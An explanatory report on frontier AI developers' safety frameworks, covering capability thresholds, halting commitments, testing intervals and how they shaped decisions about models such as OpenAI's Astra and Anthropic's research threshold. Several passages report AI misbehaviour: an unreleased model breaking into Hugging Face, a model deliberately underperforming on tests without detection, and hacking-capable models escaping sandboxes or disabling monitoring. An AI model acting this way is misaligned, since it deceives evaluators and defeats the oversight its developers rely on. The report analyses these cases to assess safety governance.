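# How AI developers' safety commitments constrain capability and deployment decisions

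## What developers have committed to, and the decisions this is meant to govern

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models states which risks it tracks, which safeguards those risks call for, and how it decides whether to proceed. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as monitoring its use, guarding it against theft, training it to refuse certain requests, or limiting who has access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other developers have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026). The frameworks address severe risks, and most cover help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research.

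Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, and they rewrite them often. The documents matter only if they change what a company does with a model or when it does it. They could do so at four main points.

### Four decisions in the life of a model

Building a model starts with pretraining, the largest training stage, in which the model learns from a large body of data. This produces the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. The first decision is whether to start pretraining. Security matters even at this point because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without any of the developer's limits on access, so protections have to be in place before there are weights to steal.

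Anthropic made a decision of this kind when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted time to tighten security and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the delay will run longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WSOC-TV, 2026).

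After pretraining, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning, setting it tasks and rewarding it for doing them well. During these runs, the model may run code and use tools inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and a flaw in the sandbox could let it out. The second decision, whether to continue, can therefore come up at any time during a run. OpenAI faced it in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and early tests suggested that a coming model called Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking skill. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A hold is a decision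 to stop or postpone something until a stated condition is met.

The third decision concerns internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use a model before its release or without releasing it. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, their Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 described in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The model can then reach far more than it could in the sandbox, while outsiders still know little about it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine developers on safety, recommended in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

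Release, the last of the four decisions, means making a model available outside the company, to everyone or to selected users. Anthropic made a decision like this before any framework existed. In the summer of 2022, Amodei held back the first Claude for more safety testing, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME, in *Inside Anthropic* (2024), judged that the choice probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, so a commitment to delay a release may be expensive to keep.

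In practice, the stages are less distinct than this. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). This combines pretraining and reinforcement learning in one stage, but companies can hold back one without the other, as they did in 2026. Models also keep improving after a review. OpenAI observed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so a model that passed one review may need to be reviewed again.

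A commitment can also cover only one of the four decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a set of practices for safer training, and The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) that they applied only to reinforcement learning. The practices did not cover internal use or release.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published and identifies nine recurring elements, with the counts below.

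| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Accountability, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |

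Most of these elements form a single if-then rule. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the framework requires specified safeguards, and the developer is supposed to stop if they are not ready. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

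The two rows on halting are the most relevant to the four decisions. According to METR's lists, six companies have both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere has neither. All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards, but three have no provision for stopping a release when those safeguards fall short.

Even these counts somewhat overstate the frameworks' commitments, because METR counts very different promises equally. It credits Microsoft with a halting condition because Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. It also credits Naver, a South Korean internet company, for a passage saying that "in theory" there may be cases in which AI systems should not be deployed. METR also used an older version of Anthropic's policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its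 commitment to pause.

### How the frameworks spread

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026). Google DeepMind had a similar policy by May 2024, when TIME published its profile. That month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

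Some companies that agreed to publish a safety framework have been slow to do so. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve. In December 2025, METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories with nothing published, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still telling Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, to publish a framework, and it gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud the same advice.

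Existing frameworks keep changing. METR's index of *Published company policies* listed Anthropic's as version 3.4 by November 2026, the ninth version in just over three years. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended this approach in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024). He compared the early frameworks to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company ships to learn from. He argued that proper research into AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish vague, provisional commitments now and improve them as they go. This is a reasonable case for a young field, but it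 also means that a commitment made this year may have changed by the time the model it was written for arrives.

### Two directions of constraint

A framework can connect safety work to a company's plans in two ways. In the first, the state of the safeguards limits how fast the company may develop capabilities and release models. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described this limit when OpenAI was bringing its training runs up to new security requirements. However long that takes, she said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, 2026).

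In the second, the capability plan sets deadlines and budgets for safety work. Suppose a developer expects the model it will train this spring to reach a threshold in October, and the safeguards for that threshold take nine months to build. Then the safeguards team has to start in January, with enough people and computing power to finish on time. Anthropic did something like this in October 2024, when it published an explicitly non-binding outline of the protections it was building for a level of capability its models had not yet reached.

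Anthropic raised the standard it wanted to meet before pretraining and delayed the start date. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). This is roughly what one would expect if January were now a deadline for the security and alignment teams.

Either direction is weak on its own. If safeguards limit the pace but nobody has planned the safety work, the model will be ready before the safeguards are, and the company must choose between leaving an expensive model idle and finding a reason to lower the standard. It may also be tempted not to declare that a model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's own argument that its old policy discouraged such declarations because they would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. If the capability plan sets safety deadlines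 but nothing depends on meeting them, missing one causes little more than embarrassment. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, is an example. The company accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it, but the goals are not hard commitments.

### Three tests for a commitment

A statement in a safety framework can constrain a company only if someone can observe whether the condition that triggers it has been met, it specifies what happens then, and it binds the person who decides.

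xAI offers an unusually clear trigger. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Anyone able to run the test can check the result, though the test belongs to xAI. Anthropic's delay is much harder to check. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining begins, as the newsletter Tech Trenches objected in *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026). Its author does believe that something moved, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

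G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the level of security that the model requires. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap if a model becomes able to speed up AI research dramatically. Unlike G42's commitment, this one does not name any activity that would have to stop in the meantime.

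Most frameworks do worst on the question of who decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal experts reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides and can accept whatever risk remains. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. Anthropic can amend its own policy, and for this reason the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy is a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause. Amodei touches on the same gap in his November essay when he asks whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. California has begun to impose requirements through a law under which large developers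 must comply with the frameworks they publish, though they still write those frameworks themselves.

An invented pair of sentences shows how far apart two promises on the same subject can be. Here is the vague one:

> We will not release highly capable models until we are confident that appropriate safeguards are in place.

And the binding one:

> If a model completes more than 20 of the 50 tasks in our published hacking test, we will not release it or let employees outside the security team use it until an outside assessor confirms in writing that our monitoring catches at least 95% of staged attacks. The chief executive cannot waive this condition, and changes to it do not apply to models already in training.

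The first sentence specifies a consequence, ruling out release, but "highly capable" has no measurable meaning, and the people who must feel confident are the ones who want to release the model. The second has a trigger that an outsider could check and a consequence that covers two of the four decisions, and it takes the final judgement away from the company's leadership. It could still be a bad rule, because the 50 tasks might miss the skills that matter, or 20 might be far too many. xAI has another numerical condition that is easy to check but very lenient, since it permits deployment as long as a model is dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a standard test.

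Precise wording makes a breach visible. Anthropic's first policy required tests of its models every three months, and when the company reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it found that the latest round had finished three days late. It reported the lapse publicly and changed the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse.

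## Capability thresholds that make safeguards a condition of proceeding

Most capability thresholds describe what a model could do or help someone do, so people at the company have to judge whether a given model fits the description. Safeguards become a condition of proceeding once they decide that it does or might. A threshold based on how many of 50 hacking tasks a model completes would need little interpretation.

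### From a described threat to a condition

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible and severe, tests can measure the capability, the tools of 2021 could not have produced the same result, and the damage would be immediate or irreversible. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion did not, and OpenAI deals with it through usage rules instead, so a model could become far better at manipulating people without coming near any of OpenAI's thresholds.

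OpenAI sets two capability levels for biology. A model reaches the lower one if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat.

OpenAI uses indirect tests to judge whether a model could help novices make a weapon, because a direct test would mean giving novices the model and waiting to see whether they produce one. The tests cover the information a weapon-maker would need at five stages, from the first idea to releasing the weapon, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. For each automated test, OpenAI decides beforehand which score would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Experts can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies.

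The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which also considers how sound the tests were. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs more study. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group receives a second report that matches each route to harm with safeguards and gives evidence that they work. The group then advises the company's leadership on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

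OpenAI attaches no number to that phrase. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* preferred the 2025 framework to its predecessor, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the document was not much of a commitment. The objection is fair, because the company judges both whether the model is dangerous and whether the protection is good enough, and an outsider can check neither judgement against a fixed standard.

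### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI describes two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of its three areas. A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical capability opens an unprecedented one.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
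| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or brings about a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

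At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity alone, it requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's reason is that a model good at hacking might break out of the sandbox or disable the monitoring that OpenAI uses to control every other risk. Security controls are the only condition for self-improvement, so a model that speeds up all of OpenAI's research could go on sale without any further safeguard in that category.

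At the Critical level in any of the three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified these safeguards as of April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Anthropic's table and its former AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first policy sorted both models and safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In October 2024, the company limited the levels to safeguards and wrote separate capability thresholds to show when a model needed a higher level. In February 2026, it stopped using levels to plan for future models because it had found a fixed list of controls too rigid. It now prefers to describe the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for protections it already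 has in place.

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a table with three columns, shortened here.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters, access controls and security measures | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
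| New chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for the few experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and propose policies for early detection | Make the same argument to a higher standard, covering well-funded attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible | Describe capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk in Risk Reports | Argue strongly that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely |
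| Automated research: full automation or dramatic acceleration of the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess alignment systematically and have outsiders review the Risk Reports | Argue strongly that outside attackers, company insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

Only the right-hand column resembles a condition of proceeding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own because, it says, no single developer can make the whole industry safe. It expects to meet the right-hand standard for known weapons and misaligned systems, but states no such expectation for new weapons and automated research, where the standard is highest.

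Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the area OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. A model reaches one of the AI research levels if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. It extends this review to large-scale internal deployment for models with advanced AI research capabilities.

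### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because testers can watch the model use it, but tests are much worse at showing that a model lacks one. When a model fails a test, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

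Many results fall between these two cases. The model does well enough on the stand-in tests to worry the experts, but no one has seen it do what the threshold describes. Anthropic was in this position when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for every earlier model. It applied the ASL-3 protections anyway and kept studying the question. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant threats did not depend much on them. A developer can thus be cautious in judging whether a model has reached a threshold and still weaken the safeguards that the threshold requires.

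OpenAI took the same approach to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. This was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model reached that level.

Precaution makes sense when one possible mistake is much worse than the other. An unnecessary filter inconveniences some legitimate users, while leaving out a necessary one could help someone kill thousands of people. Precaution also means the company doesn't have to settle a difficult scientific question before each release. But OpenAI expected its safeguards on Astra, the model discussed below, to interrupt some legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems. A cautious classification also gives the public less information than a finding would, since "treated as High" covers both a model that only just worried the testers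 and one that is well past the threshold.

Ruling out dangerous capabilities will probably become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do this unprompted. Still, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an older model.

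### How OpenAI classified Astra

Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach OpenAI's upper level, Critical. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

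The announcement listed steps that OpenAI was taking before it had a final answer. The company tightened network access and the encryption of model weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself) and planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

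Some of this might have happened anyway, because OpenAI was already tightening security after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. But the monitoring rules show one effect of the classification itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a general rule that, for models at least as capable as Sol, the company must monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. For Astra alone, OpenAI extended the rule on 7 August to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a finding of "cannot rule out" was enough to impose a substantial requirement.

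OpenAI made the formal designation 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on these, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

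This is strong evidence, though it does not match the definition exactly. The definition refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many" well-defended critical systems, while the published examples come from a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole, and if it went slightly beyond what the published examples prove, it did so in the cautious direction.

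The condition itself was the weaker part of the process. Under the 2025 framework, development had to halt until OpenAI had specified what a Critical standard would require, but OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It published the standard on 1 September, in the post that made the designation. The standard requires safeguards to prevent malicious users from developing or carrying out serious attacks, and to quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it began releasing the model two days later.

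A rewritten framework could have set the standard in advance. OpenAI planned to involve outside organisations in the rewrite it announced in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). No new edition appears to have come out by the start of December. In late September the company published early guidelines for safety cases in training and was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Its November account of safety reviews describes new procedures but does not replace the thresholds. The separate framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with new laws does not replace them either, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

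It is also unclear who does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### A threshold for the pace of research

Hacking ability is comparatively easy to demonstrate, because an attack either works or fails. It is much harder to observe whether AI is speeding up AI development, which is what Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns.

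A model meets this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic finds that the rate of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automation.

Progress doubles when a developer makes two years' worth of gains in one year. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples the computing power it uses to train its models each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold yearly gain in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the developer would have to make an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain would fall far short, because yearly gains multiply rather than add. In this example, effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months at the normal rate and about every 1.9 months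 at the accelerated rate.

Anthropic also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling its researchers' productivity. Twice as much research work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress, since the extra work may go into harder problems or have to wait for computing power.

Even after settling the arithmetic, Anthropic has to make several difficult judgements. It must compare the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, which nobody can now observe. It must also compare the current pace with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

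Anthropic added that last requirement so that AI would not cross the threshold by keeping AI progress at the same pace when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. AI would be making a dramatic difference in that case, but Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway process. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July.

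Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. On the 9-fold baseline from Anthropic's example, that would be roughly a 76-fold gain in a year, and hardly anyone could measure progress precisely enough to distinguish it from the 81-fold gain the threshold requires.

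In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. METR still thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold on 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The consequences of a "plausible" finding depend on who has to prove what. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, and METR's finding would have been enough under that standard. Anthropic's 2024 policy was similarly strict because the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under version 3.4, this threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The burden is now to prove danger rather than safety, and proof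 is harder to get for this threshold than for the others.

Anthropic eventually made that determination. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. A day later, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Zinner argues that expectations have to count, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But a forecast is harder to check, and Anthropic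 did not name the future models or state how much acceleration it expected and when. It also withheld some of its forecasts.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

A company that judges whether its own model has reached a threshold has a reason to decide that it has not, because the company bears the consequences if it has. Even if nobody lies, a team under pressure to release can resolve each doubtful point in favor of release, since the definitions contain words such as "meaningful" and "substantially" and the tests measure capabilities only indirectly. Anthropic made this argument against its own old policy.

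The history of Anthropic's research threshold is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it. Anthropic changed the definition twice while its models were approaching the threshold, and the July change excluded a case that some readers might have counted. METR also thought that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic published its reasons for each change, and a definition of something that has never happened will probably need revision as the event gets closer.

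Anthropic responded to the problem by reducing the consequences of declaring that a threshold had been met. It first announced that it had met the research threshold nine months after it dropped the commitment to pause. That is what one would expect if the old consequences had discouraged candour, though a single case cannot show this. But the policy now requires much less once the threshold is met. Anthropic's plan for that point consists of security projects, logging and assessments, with no general requirement to stop work until they are finished. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full text. Anthropic must also delay development in some cases that depend on its competitors. In November, Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold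 implied.

The treatment of Astra suggests another answer, which is to place burdens on a company while the model's status is uncertain, so that it gains less by avoiding a firm conclusion. OpenAI bore heavy burdens from 7 August, more than three weeks before the designation. This is the best evidence that a developer will apply a burdensome label to its own product, but it is a single, unusual case. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and made the designation only when it considered the safeguards ready. By 1 September, calling Astra Critical no longer blocked its release. A harder test would be a model that reached the Critical level while its safeguards were still months from completion.

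Smaller steps would also weaken a company's incentive to delay a declaration, which is strong when one declaration triggers every requirement at once. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement already partly serves this purpose, because OpenAI intends to have made significant progress by then on the larger investments that the Critical level will need.

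Outside reviewers can challenge a convenient reading, as METR did, but they work with the company's data and definition. A common measure would leave less room for interpretation than a word like "meaningful". *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom, describes OpenAI's proposal that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. But perplexity does not directly measure any particular dangerous ability, such as building a weapon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is also hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the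 values it has published, because they come from its own internal code.

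## Test intervals, safeguard deadlines, and compute and staff for safety

A developer finds out that a model has reached a threshold only by testing it. If tests are too rare, the model can keep improving past the threshold for months before anyone notices. The first safety frameworks tried to prevent this by limiting how far a model could advance between rounds of tests.

### Spacing tests by effective compute

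Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all first tied testing to increases in effective compute. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every 4-fold increase and every three months, to catch improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every 6-fold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model.

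What these multiples mean in months depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows by a factor of G each year, then after t months it has grown by a factor of G^(t/12). The next test falls due when this factor reaches the spacing multiple, m. Solving G^(t/12) = m for t gives the number of months between tests:

t = 12 × ln(m) / ln(G)

In Anthropic's example of normal progress, G is 9. At double the pace it is 81.

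| Spacing between tests | Months at 9-fold yearly growth | Months at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The intervals in the last column are half as long because 81 is 9 squared, which doubles ln(G). The 9-fold figure is an illustration, not a measurement, so the months are approximate.

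They are also averages over several models, and the count rises much faster within a single training run. A four-month run that uses computing power at a steady rate has used a quarter of its total after one month, so under a 4-fold rule the developer could test then and not again until the run finished.

Anthropic's first policy therefore added a safety margin. Its tests had to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and its effective compute grows 4-fold by the next, which leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 before the dangerous level. The developer then has 2.2 months to finish testing and then add safeguards or stop if effective compute grows 9-fold a year, or 1.1 months if it grows 81-fold.

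In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6-fold margin, because it could not confidently predict a larger model's performance with its techniques. It relied instead on rough predictions and on what it had seen in earlier models. Some of its tests also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step, so the predictions may have had too low a starting point.

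The October 2024 policy dropped the 6-fold figure and called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. It kept the 4-fold spacing and added a six-month limit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defends that limit in its changelog as allowing more thorough tests. Testing both often and thoroughly gets harder as progress speeds up. At 81-fold growth, a 2-fold spacing leaves about eight weeks between tests, and a careful laboratory study could easily take longer.

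Anthropic's current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months and contains no compute multiple. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

A calendar rule is easy to check, but it lets models advance further between tests when progress is faster. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, it triples in six months, which would have fit within the old margin, but at 81-fold yearly growth it rises 9-fold in six months and would have exceeded that margin. This matters most for internal models, because Anthropic also publishes test results in the system card for each release. An early analysis of an internal model depends on someone at the company deciding that the added risk is "significant".

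### Gains that a compute count misses

Spacing tests by effective compute makes sense if models improve mainly because developers pretrain them with more computing power or better algorithms. Reinforcement learning weakened this assumption. It can teach a model to work through a problem in many steps and correct its own mistakes, and the model's abilities can improve far more than developers would expect from the extra computing power. Tools weaken the assumption further. A developer can give a finished model a web browser and a place to run code without using any training compute, and the model may then be able to carry out an attack that it could previously only describe.

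A measure of pretraining can miss much of the progress in a developer's models, as OpenAI's own figures show. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict text, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi found little difference on the same graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason step by step. A rule that based new tests only on pretraining progress would have required hardly any during those years.

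The graph may exaggerate the flat stretch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which could affect the scores. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. But nobody disputes that reasoning made the models much more capable.

Pachocki still wants developers to base shared limits partly on perplexity, because pretraining is improving quickly again. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. Before anyone uses such a model, developers would agree on how to test it and how to challenge its safety case. They would also agree not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

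Scheduling tests by improvements in log-perplexity would work only if the steps between tests got smaller over time. Some text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. If so, testing at equal steps would allow increasingly large gains in ability between tests.

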